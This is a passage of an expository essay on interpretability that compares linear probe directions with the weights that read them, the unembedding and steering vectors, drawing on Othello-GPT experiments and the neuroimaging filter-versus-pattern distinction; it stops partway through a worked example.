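# Comparing probe directions with the weights that read them and with the unembedding

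## What a probe finds and what later layers read

A linear probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict some fact, such as whether a sentence is true, in which decade a person was born, or which pieces are on a game board. It uses one or a few directions in the space of activations. The network's later layers also read the activations, by taking dot products between them and weight vectors learned in training, and its last matrix produces the output the same way. Comparing the probe's direction with those weights is an obvious way to check whether the network uses what the probe found. Researchers disagree about what the comparison can show, partly because several different vectors are called "the direction" of a concept.

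### The residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each one into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next in terms the field still uses. Each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

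Reading means taking a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. In the simplest case, a neuron in a feed-forward layer computes *w · x* from its read-in weight vector *w* and the stream *x*. It then passes the result through a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of a second vector, its write-out weights, to the stream. The read-in and write-out vectors need not point in similar directions.

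An attention head moves information between token positions, and it reads the residual stream through three matrices. The query matrix acts on the stream at the current position, and the key matrix acts on the stream at each position the head can attend to. The dot products of the query and keys determine how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix determines what it takes, and an output matrix writes the result back to the stream. Each of the three reading matrices has as many rows as the head has internal dimensions, often 64 or 128, so a head reads a small subspace rather than a single direction. The result of comparing a probe with a head depends on which matrix is used, because a direction outside the span of the value rows may still lie in the span of the key rows. It would then affect which positions the head attends to, but not what it takes from them.

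The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final stream, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, which is the basis of the direct logit attribution method.

Because of this additive structure, multiplying an early layer's write-out weights by a late layer's read-in weights shows how strongly the late layer picks up what the early one wrote, even with many layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call the product "virtual weights". But space in the stream is scarce, since a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and one layer may remove what another wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that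 in five of seven families of open models, each layer's contribution partly cancels that of the layer just before it. A fact that a probe finds at one layer may therefore be partly gone a layer later, after only one layer has had the chance to read it in full.

### Normalisation before each read

No component reads the stream quite as it stands. Before each read the transformer normalises the vector, usually by LayerNorm, for which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give the formula

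LN(*x*) = (*x* − μ)/σ ⊙ γ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries of *x*, σ is their standard deviation, γ is a learned list of gains, β is a learned list of biases, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A common variant, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract the mean.

Most of layer normalization can be folded into the neighbouring weights. If *z* is the vector before the gain γ is applied and *w* is a neuron's row of read-in weights, then *w* · (γ ⊙ *z*) = (γ ⊙ *w*) · *z*, so the neuron effectively reads the stream with γ ⊙ *w*. Comparing a probe with read-in weights requires this folded vector, because uneven gains can make its direction very different from that of *w*. The mean subtraction can also be folded in, since it only removes one fixed direction, and the bias adds a constant.

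The division by σ cannot be folded into the weights, because σ depends on the activation. But it multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so every read at that position scales by the same factor and keeps its direction. Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with a constant in the GPT-2 models, one normalisation step at a time with some further training, and the prediction loss of the largest model rose by only about 0.03. Little of the computation seems to depend on the varying scale, at least in the GPT-2 family.

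### Presence and use

A linear probe computes a score *w · x + b* from an activation *x*, and the vector *w* is the probe direction. For a yes-or-no property, the usual way to fit the probe is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability. For a quantity such as a year, the usual method is least squares, which chooses *w* and *b* to minimize the total squared difference between the score and the true value over a set of labelled examples. Fitting the probe does not change the network.

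If the probe predicts well on new examples, a dot product can extract the information from that layer's activations. Later layers may or may not extract it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output), and note that research on linear directions often conflates the two. Probing bears only on formation, since deleting every layer above the one under study would not change the fitted *w*.

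A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, fitted a probe for calendar dates to the language model Pythia 1.4B before its first training step, and the probe explained 95.6% of the variance. The random weights had scrambled the information in the input without destroying it, and a regression with so many dimensions could recover it.

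*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, with probes that predict well but whose directions have no effect on the model's output when swapped. The researchers took 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", recorded the residual stream of Llama-2-7B at layer 8, and fitted a least-squares probe for the birth year. To test the probe's direction, they replaced the activation's component along it with the component from a person born in another decade. If the model reads the birth year there, its predicted decade should change to match. The squared error against the new decade was 13.7 both with and without the swap. A probe with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression) fitted the years less closely, but swapping along its direction reduced the error to 7.1. Swapping along a direction trained directly for its effect under swaps reduced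 it to 6.4. The angle to this trained direction was 84.7° for the plain probe and 26.3° for the ridge probe. In a toy transformer, the plain probe's angle was 89.8°.

This happens because a least-squares probe's weight along each principal component of the activations equals the covariance with the target divided by the variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is close to zero, so a slight chance correlation produces a very large weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor. Overfitting is a fair part of the explanation for Llama-2-7B, where the plain probe did much worse on prompts it had not seen. It does not explain the toy model, because there the plain probe beat the penalised one about tenfold on held-out data and still had no effect. Part of the gap between the information present in the activations and the information the model uses therefore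 comes from how the probe is fitted, and ordinary validation does not reliably reveal this.

Statistical significance is also an unreliable guide to whether a direction affects behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a direction in a small Qwen model that carried significant information about whether the model would give way, but erasing it changed nothing. Of the three directions tested, only erasing the one with the highest probe quality affected behaviour, lowering the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, a limitation noted in the paper.

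Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier, when training decoders on brain recordings. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues showed that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal, so they distinguished the filter that extracts a signal from the pattern the signal leaves in the data. Emneby and colleagues note that nobody could test those weights by intervening on them. In an artificial network, researchers can intervene freely and can also inspect the weights the next layer uses to read its input, which a brain recording doesn't provide.

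### Four vectors called "the direction"

| Vector | How researchers obtain it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | Fit a classifier or regression to labelled activations | How the activations vary, and how they covary with the label |
| Mean difference | Subtract the average activation without the property from the average with it | The two averages only |
| Read-in row | Copy it from the weights of a neuron, a head or the unembedding, gain included | The network's training; no label enters |
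| Most effective push | Differentiate the output with respect to the activation, or search by trial interventions | Everything between that layer and the output |

The probe direction and the mean difference are closely related. A least-squares probe has the direction Σ⁻¹*c*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and *c* lists the covariance of each activation entry with the label. For a yes-or-no label, *c* points along the mean difference. If the activations varied equally in all directions, the probe would point the same way. In real networks they vary very unequally, and Σ⁻¹ turns the probe towards directions with little variance.

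Fadnavis and colleagues, by contrast, derive the most effective push, to a first approximation, from the gradients of the output. They argue that it would match Σ⁻¹*c* only if the data and the network were aligned in a way that deep networks have no structural reason to satisfy. This argument applies in general, but training does adapt the weights to the activations, so whether the push matches Σ⁻¹*c* for a given concept still has to be measured.

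The vectors in the table also differ in kind. The mean difference is a displacement from one typical activation to another, so it makes sense to add it to an activation. This is the usual recipe for steering, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes as *x* + α*d*, with *d* the steering vector and α its strength. A probe direction and a read-in row are linear functionals, rules that assign a number to any activation. The difference is like that between a shopping basket and a price list. Both have one number per product, and their dot product is the bill, but adding a price list to a basket makes no sense. If only the flour is measured in grams instead of kilograms, its entry grows a thousandfold in the basket and shrinks a thousandfold in the price list. The bill stays the same, but the angle between the two lists changes.

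Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch". The practice is common, though, and has some justification. Adding α*w* raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of *w*, and if a later neuron has exactly *w* as its input weights, adding any other vector of the same length would not change its pre-activation more. Park and colleagues do not dispute that a large enough addition can produce the intended concept, but they object to the other changes it causes along the way.

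### How small a cosine is small

Researchers usually compare these vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In steering, adding a vector whose cosine similarity with a neuron's read-in row is 0.1 changes that neuron's input a tenth as much as adding an equally long vector along the row itself.

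In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the derivation. If we choose coordinates so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the second vector. That vector's squared entries add up to 1, and by symmetry each of the *d* entries contributes 1/*d* on average. So the cosine averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√*d*. For *d* = 2304, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the typical size is 0.02, which corresponds to an angle of about 89°. For *d* = 4096 it is 0.016.

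The 84.7° angle in Llama-2-7B is a cosine of 0.09, nearly six times the chance level, yet the swap along that probe direction had no effect. A cosine can be well above chance and still be too small to matter, and it is easy to confuse the two questions. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares twelve pairs of probe directions and steering vectors in a model with 4,096 dimensions, finds cosines between 0.01 and 0.09, and reports that they do not exceed the random baseline. But 95% of the random pairs in its own simulation have cosines below 0.031, so the upper end of that range is hard to attribute to chance.

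This baseline assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, but activations are not. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured an average cosine of about 0.75 between random pairs of text activations in the middle layers of one model, UniAR, because the activations all lie in a narrow cone. Patrawala and colleagues had the same problem with their opposed layers. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of −0.1 is about six standard deviations from the mean, but when they drew the vectors from the layers' actual outputs, a typical case of cancellation was only about three.

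*SteerCheck* (2026) uses stricter baselines. It compares a steering direction with random directions inside the eight leading principal components of the activations, and with directions computed from the same contrast pairs after randomly flipping each pair's sign. The second baseline keeps the data and estimation method and is meant to remove only the link with the label, but the resulting directions can still overlap with the one being tested.

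When a probe reads a fact accurately from a middle layer, researchers disagree about whether later weights read the fact along the probe's direction, and whether pushing along that direction is the way to change what the model does. Some answer yes to both. Others hold that reading and pushing require two different vectors, with a rule for converting one into the other. A third group would answer both questions by examining the weights, and a fourth expects no relation until an experiment shows one.

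## The view that one direction serves for reading and for control: the Othello models

The simplest view is that the probe direction, the read-in weights and the best steering vector are all roughly the same vector. The argument assumes that a network stores a concept linearly, so that a dot product with some vector recovers it. Later components also read through dot products, so a neuron or head that uses the concept needs read-in weights that recover it. Training shapes those weights to respond to the concept and not to whatever else varies in the residual stream, and fitting a probe does the same for the probe's vector on the same activations. A good probe should therefore end up close to the vectors that later layers read with, and adding its direction to the activations should change the network's behaviour as a real change in the concept would.

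The argument has two gaps. A network may store something it never uses, and where many vectors would recover a concept about equally well, the two kinds of training may produce different ones. The most thorough tests of how much these gaps matter have used small transformers that play the board game Othello.

### From "black and white" to "mine and yours"

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

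Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT-style transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was a token, and the network, Othello-GPT, was trained to predict the next one. It was never given the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

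To test whether Othello-GPT tracked the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly. If that had been right, the one-direction view would have failed for this model, because it assumes that the board is represented linearly.

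They also showed that the network used this information. They chose a disc to flip, computed the gradient of the nonlinear probe's error on the altered board with respect to the activation, and moved the activation down that gradient until the probe classified the disc as flipped. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers bring in information from earlier, unedited positions. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

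A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network and changed only the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. So they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. A linear probe classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the earliest point they tested and 99.6% at the best point, while a linear probe for black and white stayed at about 75%.

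Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then *m* × *t*. If the network stores *m* along some direction, activations along it are higher for black discs on black's turns and lower for black discs on white's turns. These effects cancel over a whole game, so the covariance with colour is close to zero and a linear probe for colour finds almost nothing there. Nanda confirmed the pattern by fitting separate black-and-white probes to odd and even moves, which came out as nearly exact opposites. Nanda also suspected that the nonlinear probe had learned to combine two linear features, whose turn it is and whose disc it is.

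*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that tracks where discs were placed but ignores all flips. The linear black-and-white probe's 75% accuracy is below this baseline, so it can be reached without computing flips, the network's hardest computation. The linear mine-and-yours probe closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. A researcher who had compared the black-and-white probe directions with the network's weights would probably have found a poor match and might have concluded that nothing in the network reads disc colour linearly. A mismatch between a probe and the weights can therefore come from probing for the wrong variable.

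### Steering with the probe's own vectors

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the probe's vectors could also control the network's moves, which is the most important test for the one-direction view. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" vector. They measured success on 1,000 test positions. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

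| Average errors per position | No edit | Gradient edit with the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a single vector at each layer worked at least as well as repeated gradient descent. The same approach worked for an unexpected feature, whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting the probe vector for this feature reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

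In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) extended the result to several edits at once. Adding up the probe vectors for several squares still gave close to zero errors. They also built a probe that combines a vector for each square with a vector for each disc state, instead of learning 192 unrelated directions. They could compute the ordinary probe vectors from it almost exactly. To steer with this structured probe, however, they converted its output back into an activation with a pseudo-inverse, a matrix that undoes another as nearly as possible, which also gave close to zero errors. Because both methods work, successful steering of Othello-GPT does not show whether the best vector to add is the one the probe reads with. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also searched over steering strengths separately for each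 test position, which makes low error counts easier to reach.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that steering doesn't single out one vector. Chawla and colleagues trained each network on games from two versions of Othello and fitted a separate board probe for each version. In one pairing, the second game had a different placement rule and deleted enclosed discs instead of flipping them. The two sets of probe vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, but vectors from the standard game's probe steered the other game almost as well as vectors from that game's own probe. At a cosine of 0.67, pushing along one probe's vector changes the other probe's score as much as pushing along the other probe's own vector would, if the push is one and a half times as strong. Chawla and colleagues pushed at all eight layers and note that this may be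 more than necessary. So a probe vector that steers well must have a sizeable component along whatever the network reads, but it can still be almost 50° away from another vector that works.

The same experiments also produced nearly orthogonal directions for the same fact. In another pairing, both games had identical rules, but the second used a scrambled vocabulary, so each token stood for a different square. The cosine between corresponding probe vectors was about 0.03, no better than chance. After a single rotation of the whole space at each layer, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors treated the same way. The network had learned the same arrangement twice, in different orientations, so a probe fitted to games in one vocabulary would work poorly on games in the other.

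### Reading a neuron's weights through the probe

Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not which components respond or what they do with it. With a linear probe, we can look at the model's weights directly.

Nanda and colleagues first compared probe directions with weights that write to the residual stream. When an attention head attends to a move, it adds the move's embedding multiplied by the head's value and output matrices, a vector that can be computed without running the network. They compared these vectors with the probe's "empty" vector for the same square, choosing the best-matching head in the first layer. The average cosine over 60 squares was −0.862, whereas random vectors in 512 dimensions would give values around 0.04 in magnitude. The sign is negative because a square that has been played on is no longer empty. A probe fitted only to activations had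 therefore recovered, with its sign reversed, the direction along which the first layer writes "played". A probe fitted to the stream just after that layer's attention heads could already tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy.

The probe has a row for each of the three states of a square. Adding the same vector to all three rows would not change its predictions, so only the differences between rows matter. To compare the probe with read-in weights, Nanda reduced the rows to two vectors per square, "mine minus yours" and "empty minus the average of mine and yours". He then computed the cosine similarity between each vector and the read-in weights of one neuron, a list of 512 numbers. The results fill two maps of the board, one for how ownership of each square affects the neuron and one for emptiness. Squares with values near zero on both maps hardly affect the neuron.

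The input weights of neuron 1393 in layer 5 most strongly match "empty" at C0, "yours" at D1 and "mine" at E2, three squares on one diagonal (columns are numbered from zero). On such a board, a disc on C0 would enclose the opponent's disc on D1, so C0 is a legal move. The neuron's output weights have their largest dot product with the unembedding row for C0, so the neuron raises that logit more than any other when it is active. The neuron can therefore be read as a rule that recognises this pattern and predicts the move it allows.

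This neuron also shows why a single cosine is a bad test of whether a neuron reads a feature. If a neuron weighted three perpendicular feature vectors equally and read nothing else, its cosine with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58. With six vectors, it would be 0.41. These cosines are moderate even though the neuron reads every one of those features perfectly. A better measure is how much of the neuron's read-in vector lies in the space spanned by all the probe vectors. For neuron 1393, Nanda put this at 64%. The space has at most 124 dimensions, 64 for ownership and 60 for emptiness (the four central squares are never empty), and a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length there. If the 64% also refers to squared length, the board probe accounts for most of what the neuron reads, but over a third lies outside that space.

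Nanda found the neuron before fitting any linear probe, so it provides some independent evidence for this reading. Copying its activation from one game into another that differed only in the last move restored 75% of the difference in the logit of C0. In the 1% of moves where the neuron was most active, D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held one of the player's own. Nanda got the idea for the relabelling from this neuron. But the rule is incomplete. Although nearly all strong activations came from boards with the diagonal pattern, the activation was negative on many boards with that pattern. The neuron also slightly raised the logit of D1, which makes no sense if D1 is occupied.

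The method works on other networks and neurons. *othello gpt 1* (2025), which reports a replication on a 6×6 board, describes a neuron whose read-in weights match "F2 empty", "F3 theirs" and "F4 mine", and whose write-out weights promote F2 as a move. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) uses a cruder method. It counts, for each square, the neurons whose weights have a cosine above 0.2 with the "my colour" probe. That threshold is about four and a half times the typical chance value, but by the arithmetic above it could still miss neurons that read many squares at once.

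Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the true state of the board, and the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The squares the trees relied on overlapped more with those read off from the weights and probe vectors than did the squares picked by simpler methods. To test the rules causally, Singh and colleagues chose a pattern that made a square legal, switched off the neurons whose trees included it, and compared positions with that pattern to positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.8% of the controls. The effect is specific, but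 in most targeted cases the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

The write-out weights of some layer-4 neurons closely matched the "empty" probe vectors, which was odd because the network already computes which squares are empty in its first layer. Nanda then found that the same weights matched rows of the unembedding even better, with cosines of about 0.8 to 0.9. The probe was trained on the residual stream after layer 6, where the network has largely computed its moves. A square with a high logit is almost certainly empty, so the "empty" probe had probably learned partly to read the logits. It is also possible that the network itself uses one direction for both, since only an empty square can be a legal move. A probe can align with the unembedding because its label is correlated with the output, so the cosine alone can't distinguish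 the two explanations.

### Accurate probes that do not steer

In an eight-layer network, a probe is most accurate at a different layer from the one where its directions have the most effect. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited the model's representation of the board at one layer at a time. Edits worked best in the middle layers and had no visible effect in the last two, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. The likely explanation is that the components that turn the board into moves have already read it by then, and the information stays in the residual stream because nothing removes it.

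The effect of editing also depends on the network's depth. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer version that played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network, but editing the board representation had no causal effect on the next move. With four layers and a single attention head per layer, the edits worked much as they did in the full network. The one-layer result is the clearest counterexample in Othello to the inference that a network reads the board linearly because it stores the board linearly.

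Most of the successful experiments edit several layers, which also makes the comparison with any one set of weights harder. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the stream as scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others are already using it. On this account, the board can be read from a single layer, but controlling it may require edits at several.

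In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin got good results from edits at a single layer, but found that adding the probe vector for one square could also change another. Flipping the corner disc at A1 also flipped its diagonal neighbour B2 in the network's internal board, and the network's predictions were then right for the position with both discs flipped, not the intended one. The vectors for the two squares are not perpendicular, so adding one changes the score of the other. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself stores the squares with some overlap or the probe had learned that one disc is a weak clue to the other.

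A probe's pseudo-inverse avoids this kind of spillover. If *W* is the matrix of probe vectors, the scores for an activation *x* are *s* = *Wx*. The pseudo-inverse *W*⁺ maps scores back to the shortest activation that produces them, or comes as close as possible. If the probe vectors are linearly independent, adding a column of *W*⁺ to the activation raises one score and leaves the others unchanged. The columns equal the probe vectors only if those vectors are perpendicular and of unit length. Using *W*⁺ therefore means giving up the literal claim that we should add the same vector we read with, although the vectors we add are still computed entirely from the probe.

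Baldwin replaced the stream's entire activation at a position rather than editing one square. He computed the new activation from the board of an unrelated game. It lay entirely in the space spanned by the probe vectors, which has at most 192 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so the replacement erased everything else at that position. The network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, errors were lowest at layers 4 and 5, though the probes were most accurate at layer 6. Replacing the activation too early let later layers restore the original board from earlier positions, while replacing it too late erased progress already made in finding legal moves. I found no stronger evidence in this literature that the probes' space, as distinct from any single probe vector, contains most of what the middle layers need.

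Two other probes by Baldwin show that similarly accurate directions can have very different effects when added to a network's activations. A probe for whose turn it is reached over 99% accuracy, and adding its vector after the first layer made the network rebuild nearly the whole board from the other player's side. The second probe was for a feature Baldwin had planted in a new set of training games. Each game had a "player type", a preference for one corner of the board, and players made the move closest to that corner 80% of the time. A linear probe on a network trained on these games identified the player type with up to 99% accuracy. Adding its vector, even at several layers, could change the move the network ranked highest but never fully reversed the network's preference, and stronger interventions made all moves about equally likely, legal or not.

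The control experiment suggests why. The same kind of probe reached 93% accuracy on the original network, which had not been trained on biased players' games. This was possible because a game with many discs in one corner probably came from a player who prefers that corner. So the probe could get most of its accuracy from the board alone. When Baldwin added the player-type vector, the network's representation of the board changed immediately, then recovered over the next layers. The vector was at least partly a mixture of board directions, so adding it changed the represented discs as well as the preference.

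### Many small rules instead of one board

The original network also does not always compute the board in early layers and then read it in later ones. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the unembedding, applied to that layer's output, ranked exactly the legal moves highest. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. With few empty squares left, most of them legal, a shortcut that ignores much of the board may be enough. Board edits still worked in 1,000 endgame positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Editing the directions therefore changed the network's predictions even though it apparently had another way to find the legal moves, so a successful edit does not show that the network normally depends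 on the edited direction.

Singh and colleagues build on the results of Lin and co-workers, who argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that are often right, rather than with one general procedure. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one of these rules, carried out by neuron 421 in layer 1. The neuron's write-out weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", and it fires when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often correct, since a disc on A4 can flip the line next to it. But in 7 of the 50 games examined, the neuron fired even though B4 or C4 should have stayed "mine", and the network did not reach the right answer until layers 1 to 4.

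Such rules are compatible with shared directions and help to explain them. If dozens of unreliable neurons each provide evidence about the same disc, adding their outputs along one common direction is a convenient way to combine that evidence, and later neurons can read the total. But the probe's score in an early layer is only a partial sum, so a neuron that reads it there may respond to a value that later outputs overturn.

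### How far the result generalises

Linear board representations appear in more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used linear probes both to read and to edit the board representation in a network trained on chess games.

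However, steering is more fragile than reading. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) kept the architecture and training fixed and changed only the rules. One variant let players place a disc next to any of their own, another stopped enclosed discs from flipping, and a third combined both changes. Linear probes decoded the board well in every variant, but each simplification made edits along the probes less effective. This is easy to understand in the variant that only removed flipping, because every game then fills in the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's colour follows from its square. Steering also worked much less well in the variant that changed only the placement rule, which is more surprising because the network still has to track the whole board to predict legal moves.

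Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the task leads the network to compress its history into the variables the probe is meant to recover. They also tested a simulated world of two moving discs, which the network received only as a row of brightness values. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions, but steering along the probes' directions failed. A separate map, trained to predict activations from positions, could set the network's state, so the positions could be edited and the probes' directions were the wrong way to do it.

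An Othello network's behavior can depend as much on its training data as on the rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work by Vafa and co-workers on a network trained on championship games. Unlike the one trained on random games, this network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes on the random-game network separate legal from illegal moves, but they left open whether pushing its activations along the probe directions would make it play illegal moves.

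Standard Othello is thus a favourable case for the one-direction view. The board determines exactly which moves are legal, many neurons depend on the same few facts about each square, and researchers can fit a probe with 512 inputs to millions of games. The birth-year probe on Llama-2-7B, whose direction had no effect, had eight times as many inputs and far fewer examples. Large language models offer at least one similar success, an output-format feature that a single vector both detects and controls, but for most concepts no known rules specify what the network must track. The Othello networks show that one vector can work well for both reading and control, but they give reason to expect this mainly where prediction depends heavily on the variable. Brodjian's variants suggest that even heavy dependence may not be enough.

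## The view that detecting and steering need different vectors

In the two-disc experiment of Brodjian and colleagues, accurate probes gave the wrong directions for steering. Researchers who analyse brain recordings have an explanation for results like this. The vector that best detects a signal has to cancel everything else that varies in the data, so it usually differs from the vector along which the signal appears. For neural networks, this argument implies that it is better to detect a concept with a probe and steer with the mean difference.

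### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) makes this argument about classifiers that predict a mental state from many recording channels, such as the electrodes of an EEG cap. Neuroscientists often took a large weight on a channel to mean that the channel picked up the brain activity of interest. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on this interpretation could cut in the wrong place.

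Their simplest example has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves the pure signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). Channel 2 contains none of the signal, but its weight equals channel 1's in magnitude because subtracting it removes the disturbance.

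Haufe and colleagues call a vector like (1, −1) a filter because its dot product with the data extracts the signal. The signal's pattern, (1, 0), lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The data equal the pattern times the signal, plus the noise. In a neural network, the channels are the entries of the activation vector, and a probe direction is a filter.

Multiplying a filter *w* by the data's covariance matrix Σ converts it into a pattern, up to a scale factor. Each entry of Σ*w* is the covariance between one channel and the filter's output. In the heartbeat example, the filter's output is the pure signal, which has no covariance with channel 2, so channel 2 correctly gets an entry of zero.

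How much this matters depends on the noise. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a single distractor 60% and random noise the rest. Over 100 simulated datasets, the weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.76 at best, while the converted patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers also put large weights on a corner of the grid with no task-related activity, and did so consistently across datasets. A significance test would have correctly confirmed those weights, since the classifier depends on them, but they don't show where the signal is.

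### The best filter for two classes

For a yes-or-no concept, both vectors have simple formulas. Suppose that the average activations with and without the concept differ by δ, and that activations scatter around both averages in the same way, with covariance matrix *S*. A probe *w* then gives scores whose averages differ by *w* · δ and whose variance within each class is *w* · *Sw*. To detect the concept well, the probe needs a large gap compared with the spread, so the best *w* maximises

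(*w* · δ)² / (*w* · *Sw*)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that *Sw* must point along δ. The length of *w* makes no difference, so we can take *w* = *S*⁻¹δ, which statisticians call the Fisher discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that if the scatter is Gaussian, no other score has a higher AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

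Multiplying this filter by *S* returns δ. Researchers usually have the covariance of all the activations together, which also includes the gap between the classes: Σ = *S* + *p*(1 − *p*)δδᵀ, where *p* is the share of positive examples. The extra term turns any vector into a multiple of δ, so Σ*w* still points along δ. The best probe's pattern is therefore the mean difference.

The same algebra gives a reason to steer with the mean difference. Of all the pushes that raise the probe's score by a given amount, the shortest is along *w*. But if we measure the size of a push *v* by *v* · *S*⁻¹*v*, which is large when activations vary little in that direction, the smallest push is along *Sw*, the mean difference. By this measure, steering with the mean difference is the least unusual way for the network to reach that score.

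When Haufe and colleagues' conversion is applied to several probes at once, each resulting push leaves the other probes' scores unchanged. The pseudo-inverse does this too, but it gives the shortest such pushes, while the conversion gives the least unusual ones. With a single probe, the pseudo-inverse returns the probe's own direction, so it protects only features for which someone has fitted a probe. Othello researchers could fit probes for the whole board, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features.

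### Three readers

A small example shows what happens in the layers that read the activation. Let the activation have two entries, with

δ = (2, 0) and *S* = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

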